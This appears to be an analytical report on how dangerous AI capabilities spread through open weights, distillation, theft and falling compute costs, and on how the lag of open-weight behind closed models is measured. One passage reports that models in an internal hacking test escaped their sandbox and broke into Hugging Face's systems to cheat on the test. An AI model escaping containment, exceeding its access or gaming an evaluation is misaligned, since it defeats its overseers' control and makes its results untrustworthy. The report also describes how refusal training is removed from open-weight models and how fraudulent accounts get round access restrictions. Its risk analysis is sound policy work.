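# How fast different dangerous AI capabilities spread

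## What it means for a dangerous capability to spread

An AI model has a dangerous capability when it can do something that could help cause large-scale harm, either through someone's misuse or through the model's own actions. Such a capability tends to appear first in frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, which few companies can afford to build. Over the following months or years, many more people gain access to it. Researchers call this spread diffusion, and its speed determines how long governments, companies and hospitals have to prepare.

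For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. Dangerous capabilities tied with reckless competition between developers for the highest expected severity. On average, the experts gave these capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if institutions carried on as usual. A catastrophe could be, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These figures are averaged opinions, and nobody can check them against a record of past catastrophes.

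Four capabilities come up often in this debate. Cyber offence is the ability to break into computer systems. A typical task is to find an unknown flaw in a company's server software and write a program that exploits it. Biological assistance is help with laboratory work on dangerous organisms, such as working out why an attempt to grow a virus keeps failing. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do, for example by talking an undecided voter into favouring one candidate. Long autonomous work means finishing a job of many steps without supervision, such as building and testing a program that would take a skilled programmer a full day. Researchers measure it by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Unlike the other three, long autonomous work is harmless in itself and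 becomes dangerous mostly by amplifying other skills. For instance, an intrusion that moves through a whole network combines long autonomous work with hacking.

Each dangerous capability that spreads is a fixed level of ability, which Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes from the moving frontier. A government can track how advanced the best models are by watching a handful of very large developers. It has a harder job if it is worried that a novice might take down a power grid, because the level of skill needed stays the same while the cost of reaching it falls. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between knowing what a capability will allow and its wide availability.

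### From skill to harm

The word "spread" can refer to at least four different events, which are often confused. Skill means that a model somewhere can do the task, perhaps only inside the company that built it. Access means that many people can use such a model without effective restrictions. Results means that those people can turn its output into something that works in the world, such as a computer intrusion or a living culture. Harm is the damage that follows if defences then fail.

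Some people need much more than access to a model to get results, while others need little else. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the rungs are that actor's money, expertise, equipment and contacts. A model can supply some missing rungs. A state laboratory may have lacked only one or two, while a novice with the same model may still be far from the gate.

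A short delay at one stage often goes with a long delay at another. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The models' skill led to a working intrusion almost at once, and no member of the public needed access to them, because a model that acts on its own can skip the access stage. A criminal who wanted to mount the same attack would have had to wait for someone to release a comparable model or find a way around the restrictions on a paid service.

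In biology, the long delay comes later, between good written help from models and reliable help with laboratory work. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with participants who had only the internet. That is a large uplift, meaning people did much better with a model than with the other resources they would have used. But a separate trial, which put 153 participants in a laboratory, found that using a model had no significant effect on whether they completed the multi-stage work. That trial tested models from mid-2025, and its sample was small enough that it could easily have missed a modest effect.

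Persuasive text costs almost nothing to produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with over 100 expert contributors, reports that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. Finding people to read it is the slow part. CSIS points out that political influence requires an audience and a presence on the platforms, which a model does not supply. For long autonomous work, the bottleneck is hardware. Anyone with a decent internet connection can download a capable model, but most people who do so don't own the chips needed to run hundreds of copies for days.

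### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections between the model's simple processing units. Training adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe two main steps in training. In pre-training, developers run huge amounts of text, images or audio through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they shape the model's behaviour or sharpen particular skills such as coding, which takes less computation but a lot of human labour.

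Training compute is the computation used to make a model, and running compute is the computation used each time someone uses it. The distinction matters for diffusion because different people pay for each. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but someone who downloads the finished weights pays none of that. They still pay to run the model, and that cost has grown with "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

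The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can check who they are, filter what goes in and out, ban accounts and withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, change it and run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why several of the usual safeguards then stop working. A filter is a separate program, so a user can leave it switched off. The model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in the weights, but further training can undo it, and people have already produced thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards trained away. According to the paper, the most a developer can realistically hope for is to make such tampering onerous.

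A developer cannot recall an open-weight model because many other people have copies. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to OpenAI's closed GPT-4o model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that it released in August 2025 and that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters casual wrongdoers, but a determined one will find a copy elsewhere.

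Testing the model only as released is therefore not enough. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks evaluators to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through further training. It also says an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a level of ability that might be tolerable behind a company's controls. This seems right, though removing a safeguard only exposes skills that the weights already contain, so there is less to expose if the developer kept whole fields of science out of the training data. Casper and colleagues read the research so far as suggesting that filtering out whole fields can give a model more durable safeguards, while filtering out only niche science topics, or material tied to simpler tendencies such as toxicity, does not.

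Defenders benefit from the same freedom. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face needed to analyse the attack logs, but Anthropic's closed models refused to do it, according to James's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. It ran the model on its own servers, so the attacker's data and the passwords and keys in the logs stayed within the company.

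### The routes

A capability can spread in five ways. The most laborious is independent training, in which another developer with enough chips, data and skilled staff builds a comparable model from scratch. As costs fall, more developers can do this, a trend that Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Developers share less know-how than they once did. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023, so methods now spread mainly through leaks, parallel invention and people changing jobs.

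Capabilities spread fastest through the release of weights, because one company's decision gives everyone the whole model at once. Open-weight models match the capabilities of closed-weight models after a lag that most estimates put at between several months and a year.

Capabilities also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a small-scale case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for a model made by Alibaba, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling on an industrial scale, collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through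 some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, one of them, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic is an injured party and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, but others have backed its broad claim. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on the practice. The advisory named six companies, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

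Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. Distillation copies selected skills from a leading model, not all of them. Anthropic saw the three companies collecting mostly coding, tool use and multi-step agent skills, and its list does not include biology. If other distillers have the same commercial priorities, distillation will spread the ability to hack and work autonomously further and faster than laboratory knowledge.

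Anyone who stole a model's weights would get all of its capabilities, and the model might be one that its developer considered too dangerous to sell. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could hold off the most capable attackers.

Paid access is by far the most common route. It is also the most limited, because the developer keeps control of the model and can refuse a customer. But this control is imperfect. Anthropic describes resellers who pass on access to Claude through networks of fake accounts, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time. Whether a paid service counts as access in the sense used here therefore depends on how well its restrictions hold against people trying to get around them.

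### What might set the speed

This report tests the hypothesis that a capability spreads only as fast as its scarcest input. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the inputs to an AI capability as data, algorithms and compute, together with the people who combine them. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, and the original owner still has them. Chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, who can decline to sell. Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey, spreads even more slowly because it moves with the people who have it.

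The hypothesis makes testable predictions about the four capabilities. Persuasion should spread fastest, since it seems to need few scarce resources other than an audience. Cyber offence should come close behind, because code is plentiful and, as CSIS notes, developers can easily check whether it works, which makes the skill easy to train. Long autonomous work should spread as fast as the compute for running models gets cheaper. Biological assistance should be the slowest to produce results, because it requires laboratory skill and perhaps data that developers deliberately leave out.

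The rival hypothesis is that all these capabilities spread together through general-purpose models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that the skills in biology, chemistry and coding that make a frontier model worth paying for seem to be the same ones that make it dangerous. If so, a developer who catches up in general ability would also catch up in everything else, including hacking and virology, without trying to. Pilz and colleagues likewise expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they allow for exceptions among specialised biology tools. AlphaFold, for example, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

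One result from OpenAI's pre-release testing of gpt-oss-120b supports the rival hypothesis. The open-weight model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on questions about troubleshooting and tacit knowledge in biology, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Under the first hypothesis, this was the skill most likely to lag. But the test was written, so it measured what a model can tell someone about laboratory work, not what that person can then do. The best models also all scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance, which makes the test poor at showing which models are behind.

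The clearest way to test the two hypotheses against each other is to measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones in hacking, biology, persuasion and autonomous work. If the lag is roughly the same for all four, the rival hypothesis is right about how models spread, and any difference in the timing of harm must arise afterwards, from the need for chips, laboratories and audiences. If the lags differ by many months, and are longer for capabilities that need scarcer inputs, the first hypothesis holds for the models themselves as well as for the people using them.

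## Compute: why a given capability gets cheaper

Capabilities would spread even if nobody released a model or copied a rival, because the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a common test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. Pilz and colleagues, who cite these figures, offer a simple formula for roughly estimating how long followers would trail the leaders if falling costs were all that mattered. Open-weight models have caught up much faster than this estimate.

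### From money to performance

A developer spends i dollars on computation for training, which buys b = f_h(i) operations at that year's prices for chips and cloud computing. The function f_a represents the quality of the developer's algorithms, including the network's design and training methods. It converts operations into performance, p = f_a(b). Performance as a function of spending is therefore p = f_a(f_h(i)).

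Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word in text it has not seen. A capability is what the model can do as a result, such as write working code. Pilz and colleagues distinguish the two because performance improves smoothly, while a capability can appear fairly suddenly.

A given capability gets cheaper because both chips and algorithms improve. The amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every two years. Algorithms have improved faster. In image recognition, the number of operations needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

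These improvements shift the whole curve on a graph of performance against spending. A fixed level of performance now costs less, which is the access effect, and a fixed budget now buys more performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. The two effects always occur together because they are the same shift measured along different axes.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors and a "Capability X", which a model has once its performance passes a certain level. A large developer spends heavily to advance the frontier, a mid-sized company spends a moderate amount, and an individual spends very little. At first none of them can afford to train a model with Capability X. The large developer can afford it after one round of improvements, the company after another, and the individual eventually. By then the large developer has moved well beyond X and may have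 found a Capability Y that the others cannot yet afford.

The newsletter Interconnects describes a similar pattern in the market. The best closed models keep gaining the ability to do more valuable tasks, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". A software company may lose customers by being a step behind, but being behind won't necessarily stop an intruder who only needs X.

### How fast the price falls

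*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. According to the research group Epoch AI, this means that each year developers need about a sixth as much training compute to reach the same capability. The estimate comes from a statistical analysis that separates the effect of extra compute on the models' improvement from that of better software. Combined with the 1.4-fold annual improvement in hardware, it means that a given capability becomes about 6 × 1.4 = 8.4 times cheaper each year.

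Suppose that training a model with Capability X costs $100 million today. Then:

cost after t years = $100 million ÷ 8.4ᵗ

The cost reaches $1 million when 8.4ᵗ = 100, so t = ln 100 ÷ ln 8.4, or about 2.2 years. It takes as long again to reach $10,000. If the company has a budget of $1 million and the individual has $10,000, the company gets X about 2.2 years after the large developer, and the individual about 4.3 years after the large developer. Each tenfold fall in cost takes about 13 months.

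These dates depend heavily on the algorithmic rate, which is uncertain. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an earlier estimate that language models' efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, or improves about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would take about three and a half years to fall to $1 million. Kembery also cites a think-tank projection that training costs for a given capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. If costs fell 8.4-fold a year, they would fall more than 40,000-fold over the same period.

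The sixfold figure describes general ability, so it cannot show whether hacking gets cheaper faster than virology. It also covers only the final training run. A developer who does not know the training recipe has to find it through experiments first, and experiments account for most of the compute spending at AI companies, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Most of the fall comes from algorithms, and recent figures from Anthropic support this. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

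This is a problem for rules that identify risky models by the computation used to train them. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, then in about 15 months developers could use 10²⁵ operations to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers start at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At the same rate of improvement, the lower threshold would stay useful for a little over a year longer.

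On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) worries that computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models, if they cannot already. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, and that the largest may have used more.

### Thresholds and ceilings

Capabilities that require more performance reach small actors later. Language models trained with little compute struggle to write coherent sentences, and they become good enough for a chatbot only when trained with more. Pilz and colleagues call such a point a performance threshold, though they note that most thresholds are rapid improvements and not sudden jumps. If one capability needs ten times as much compute as another, someone on a fixed budget will get it about 13 months later. Hacking could therefore spread more slowly than persuasive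 writing because it takes a bigger model, even if both needed the same data and know-how. Some specialised biology tools have a very low threshold.

Some tasks also have a ceiling, beyond which better performance is of little or no use. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer buys a noticeable advantage. A ceiling can be technical, if a model has already learned everything it can about the task from its training data. It can also be practical. For example, a voice-controlled device that only needs to recognise a fixed set of commands is no more useful if it understands rarer words. In both cases the leaders stop pulling ahead while costs continue to fall, so smaller actors can catch up completely.

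If hacking ability reached a ceiling, that could be bad for defenders. Pilz and colleagues point out that in a zero-sum contest, such as a lawsuit or high-speed trading, even a slight edge over the opponent can be worth a lot. A company that defends its network with a stronger model than the intruder's has such an edge, and would lose it at the ceiling.

### Why open models catch up sooner

The formula suggests that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should reach a given capability about 13 months later. Many Chinese and open-weight developers are in roughly this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of only four months since January 2026. If costs fall 8.4-fold a year, they halve in four months. The followers are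 therefore doing about as well as the formula would predict if they had half the leaders' compute rather than a tenth, which leaves a roughly fivefold difference to explain.

Part of the explanation may be that people overestimate the gap. Total spending includes experiments and serving customers, and the gap in training compute is probably smaller. Kaplan says public estimates of the compute used to train Claude have typically been too high, which would mean rivals had a smaller gap to close than outsiders thought. But if Anthropic needs so little compute because its algorithms are better, a rival with the same number of chips would still fall behind.

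Distillation probably accounts for more of the difference. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports the results of an experiment in which smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family were trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, with AIME the harder of the two. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. Active parameters are the weights a model uses at each step.

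| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH, where R1 was close to the maximum, but loses almost two-thirds of R1's score on AIME. On the science questions, it does only somewhat better than guessing. If dangerous skills behave the same way, distillation will quickly put the easier ones into models small enough to run on a laptop, while harder skills and broad expert knowledge will need a larger model.

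Epoch AI tentatively concludes that, across a broad range of skills, distillation may make a follower's compute several times more effective. The evidence is patchy. For example, the open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but its developers also used methods other than distillation. A developer who wants only one narrow skill, as someone building a hacking tool might, can save much more compute.

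Distillation doesn't need much data either. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion from Claude. But a distilled model can be better at benchmarks than at real work. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model typically also needs large-scale training by trial and error, which the follower has to pay for.

A severalfold saving from distillation would account for most of the fivefold difference. Both figures are rough, so the match is too, but distillation is the best single explanation available.

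Leaked and copied methods probably explain less, though they do spread. A small academic team came close to reproducing the protein program AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months, some with several times less training compute. But even a follower who learned a method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders can also copy ideas from open models.

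AI developers also guard information that could help their competitors. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers".

Free weights let a capability spread quickly to people who could never train a model themselves. In the worked example, the individual has to wait 4.3 years to afford Capability X, but only 2.2 years if the company publishes its weights as soon as it has trained the model. Whether to publish is a business decision that companies keep revising. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Baidu switched from closed to open models after DeepSeek released R1's weights.

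The four-month figure also leaves out unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Rivals can distil a model only if they can query it, so if leading companies withhold more of their best models, the true lag could grow while the published one stays the same.

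### Running a model on a gaming card

Someone who downloads a model still needs hardware to run it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top-end gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. For instance, a Qwen3 model with about 30 billion parameters, released in July 2025, scored 53 on an index that combines several benchmarks, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December. The best models had also improved by then, with GPT-5 scoring 69 that August. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

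Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the group's findings up to October 2026, has no newer measurement of this kind. The closest thing to an update is a forecast from Ahmad Osman's talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair 2026, summarised by AI Engineer (2026). Osman expects one of the same gaming cards to run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, which Hugging Face used after the July intrusion, in roughly 18 months, by late 2027. Open-weight models already trail the closed frontier by some months, so the forecast implies a total lag of nearly two years between the closed frontier and a gaming card, much longer than the lag measured in 2025. The forecast is one person's guess, though Osman calls it conservative.

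Most people will rent computation or pay for a service instead. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares the cost of running models on benchmarks in different years. The price of achieving a given score in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or software engineering fell 5- to 10-fold a year because of competition between providers, better hardware and better algorithms. This is close to the 8.4-fold fall in the worked example, although that example is about the cost of training. Mozilla executive Raffi Krikorian told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

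Achieving the best scores has become more expensive, however. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with costlier models. Long autonomous tasks add to the cost because the model has to run for hours or days.

### Where the assumptions fail

The basic formula assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, which is far from true. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold.

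Suppose the large developer in the worked example had $400 million to spend on Capability X instead of $100 million. It would get X about eight months earlier, but the company with $1 million would get it on the same date, because that date depends only on chip prices and the quality of algorithms. The lag would grow from 2.2 years to about 2.8 only because X had appeared sooner.

Heavy spending by the leaders therefore gives everyone else more warning without delaying when the capability becomes cheap. It may even make the capability cheap sooner, since rivals can start to distil X as soon as they can use it. Followers will also catch up sooner if they spend more themselves.

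The formula also holds only if everyone has the same methods. If secrecy limited the improvement in the followers' algorithms to threefold a year, the company would wait 3.2 years for X instead of 2.2. Large developers that design their own chips, such as Google, probably pay less for computation, which also lengthens the wait for followers.

Even methods that everybody knows may help the largest developers most. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses algorithmic advances that do little for small training runs and more as the runs grow. In an invented example, one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If many advances are like this, the price will fall more slowly as it approaches what an individual can afford. In that case, the worked example's date for the company may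 be about right and its date for the individual too early.

Pilz and colleagues also assume that there is enough training data. If all developers run out of the same public text, the leaders reach a limit and the followers catch up. But if one developer has data that nobody else can get, the capability may stay with that developer however cheap compute becomes.

How small a useful model can be also depends on its training data. The amount of training data per parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Recent models use 20 times as much as a 2022 study suggested was optimal. Developers accept the extra training because small models are cheaper to run, so models that fit on a gaming card need unusually large amounts of data for their size. Stronger models can write some of this data, including millions of mathematics and programming exercises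 with answers that a computer can check, but they are a poor source of unpublished laboratory results.

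## Measuring how far open models trail closed ones

To measure an open-weight model's lag at release, an evaluator finds the first closed model that scored at least as well and counts the days between the two releases. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. A month later Kimi was still the best open-weight model, so the lag measured to that date had grown to 93 days, although Kimi's score had not changed.

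### One score per model

The subtraction requires a single score for every model. Such scores are hard to get because evaluators have rarely run models from different years on the same tests. New tests replace old ones once the best models get almost everything right.

One solution comes from the statistics of school examinations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, treats models as students and test questions as exam questions. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI (2026) estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each question, choosing the values that best fitted the right and wrong answers. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is:

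p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. Because each question has its own difficulty, evaluators can compare a model they ran only on hard tests with one they ran only on easy tests, if they also ran other models on both.

CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so if DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses for its own estimates, also combines many benchmarks into one number, but each point represents a much larger difference in capability.

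### Months and points

The gap between open and closed models can be measured in months or in points, and one measure can shrink while the other grows. Suppose a closed model scores 150 on 1 January, and a minor update raises the top closed score to 152 in March. An open-weight model reaches 150 on 1 May. The next day, a closed developer releases a model that scores 160. On 1 August, a new open-weight model scores 153.

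| Date | Best closed model | Best open model | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 152 | 150 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 May | 160 | 150 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 August | 160 | 153 | 7 | 3 |

The jump on 2 May makes the gap in points five times as large but leaves the gap in months unchanged, because the open model still matches what closed models could do on 1 January. In August the lag falls to three months, because the first closed model to score at least 153 was the one from 2 May. A score of 159 would have given the same lag. So after a jump, the lag can be the same whether an open model has barely passed the old frontier or almost reached the new one.

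When the best closed models barely improve, the measured lag becomes too sensitive instead. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), closed models improved little on GPT-4 between early 2023 and mid-2024 because OpenAI was concentrating on making it cheaper and faster. Meta released the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B at the end of that period. A 2024 Epoch AI report, covered by TIME, found that Llama had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, and put the general lag at about a year. Raschka's calculation gives Llama a lag of 71 days. Epoch AI's later index rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time, which makes the lag roughly zero. On that index, Llama was only two points from Claude and about as far from the original GPT-4. With scores so close together, a small change in the scale can change the measured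 lag by a year.

Measuring the gap in months is more useful for anyone who has to prepare a defence by a certain date, but the gap in points matters more when an intruder's model is competing directly against a defender's.

### The general gap since 2023

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). The average gap in points was 7 (interval 0 to 14). The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported in May 2026 corresponded to a gap of 8 points (interval 7 to 11).

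The rise from three months to four is well within the uncertainty, and Epoch AI had also changed its method. The earlier estimate measured how long open models took to reach each score. The later one measured the lag on every day from 1 January to 28 May, so it also counted the time when the best open model was getting older, as Kimi did in November.

Both estimates depend on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples the benchmark results and recalculates the scores. In the May analysis, Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these resamples. If Epoch AI had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

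The longer figure fits better with the 8-point gap. According to Epoch AI, the top score among closed models on this index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

The generous rule also makes capabilities harder to compare. When a skill has fewer tests, its scores are noisier, and an open model is more easily counted as matching a closed one. Poorly measured capabilities will therefore seem to spread faster than well-measured ones.

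The lag on narrower tests can differ from the lag on the general index. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that open models were about seven months behind closed ones on questions about assembling IKEA furniture, which test visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs from three builds. Models' scores on this test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag was substantial.

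Raschka's figures, from 3 December 2026, are the most recent. He gives a lag of 93 days for Kimi and 177 days for Ergo, Amazon's new model and the best American one with open weights. Kimi was 31 points behind the leading closed model, and Ergo was 45 points behind. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that on a different index from the same testing firm, Kimi was only three points behind the best closed model in October and ahead of Fable 5.1. On general indexes, the best open-weight models are two to six months behind closed ones at release.

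### Tests that developers can prepare for

Developers can train their models on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, or on the questions themselves if these end up in the training data. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do more of this, because their models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests. If so, its estimate that open models trail closed ones by four months is too low.

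DeepSeek V4 shows how much the choice of tests can matter. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, CAISI judged the model to be about as good as closed models released two months earlier. On the tests CAISI had chosen before seeing any results, the model performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out that DeepSeek's own paper put the lag at roughly three to six months.

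CAISI's results for individual tests suggest that secrecy is only part of the explanation:

| Test | What it covers | Public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Mostly not | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 78% | 44% |
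| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Yes | 71% | 32% |

Both models do well on the first two tests, which leaves little room for a gap. The two tests with unpublished questions show gaps of more than 30 percentage points, as one would expect if developers had tuned their models to public tests. But the largest gap is on the hacking puzzles, which are public (CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of them). These puzzles are hard, and DeepSeek may have had no reason to prepare for them, since it did not report a result. The private tests may therefore show larger gaps partly because they are harder, or because they test skills that open-weight developers have neglected.

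Estimates of the lag differ for the first reasoning models. Raschka's index puts DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, 130 days behind the closed frontier, which is the time since OpenAI had released o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues, using different tests, found that open models took 8.5 months to close the same gap. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, describes a private test on which open models had still not caught up after 11 months.

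That last result points to a further bias. Some methods can calculate a lag only after an open model has caught up, so they leave out closed models that remain unmatched, which are likely to include those that take longest to match.

### How evaluators run the models

Whoever runs an open model has to set it up, whereas a closed model comes as a finished service. Poor settings, or a hosting company that compresses the weights too much, can lower an open model's scores and make the lag look longer than it is. This risk is greater for private tests, because an evaluator who wants to keep the questions secret may avoid the developer's own service.

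For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on rented servers, and reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to check for errors. The measured gap still depended on the prompt. CAISI used one recommended by Z.ai that told the model how to format its answers, and GLM-5.2 scored within about 1.5 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower, which would have made the gap several times as large.

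Evaluators may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it may underestimate models' maximum capabilities, because it often cannot train them further and does not give them as much computation as possible. This affects tests of open and closed models alike, but outsiders can keep training an open model afterwards, so the version a determined group uses may trail closed models by less than the version the evaluator tested.

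Closed models raise a similar difficulty, because CAISI tested them with their filters off, while the public uses them with the filters on. If the filters block a skill well, most people may have no access to it until an open model catches up. The lag then measures the time between a developer having the skill and the public having it, rather than how long the public waits for a cheaper version.

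### Closed models that nobody can buy

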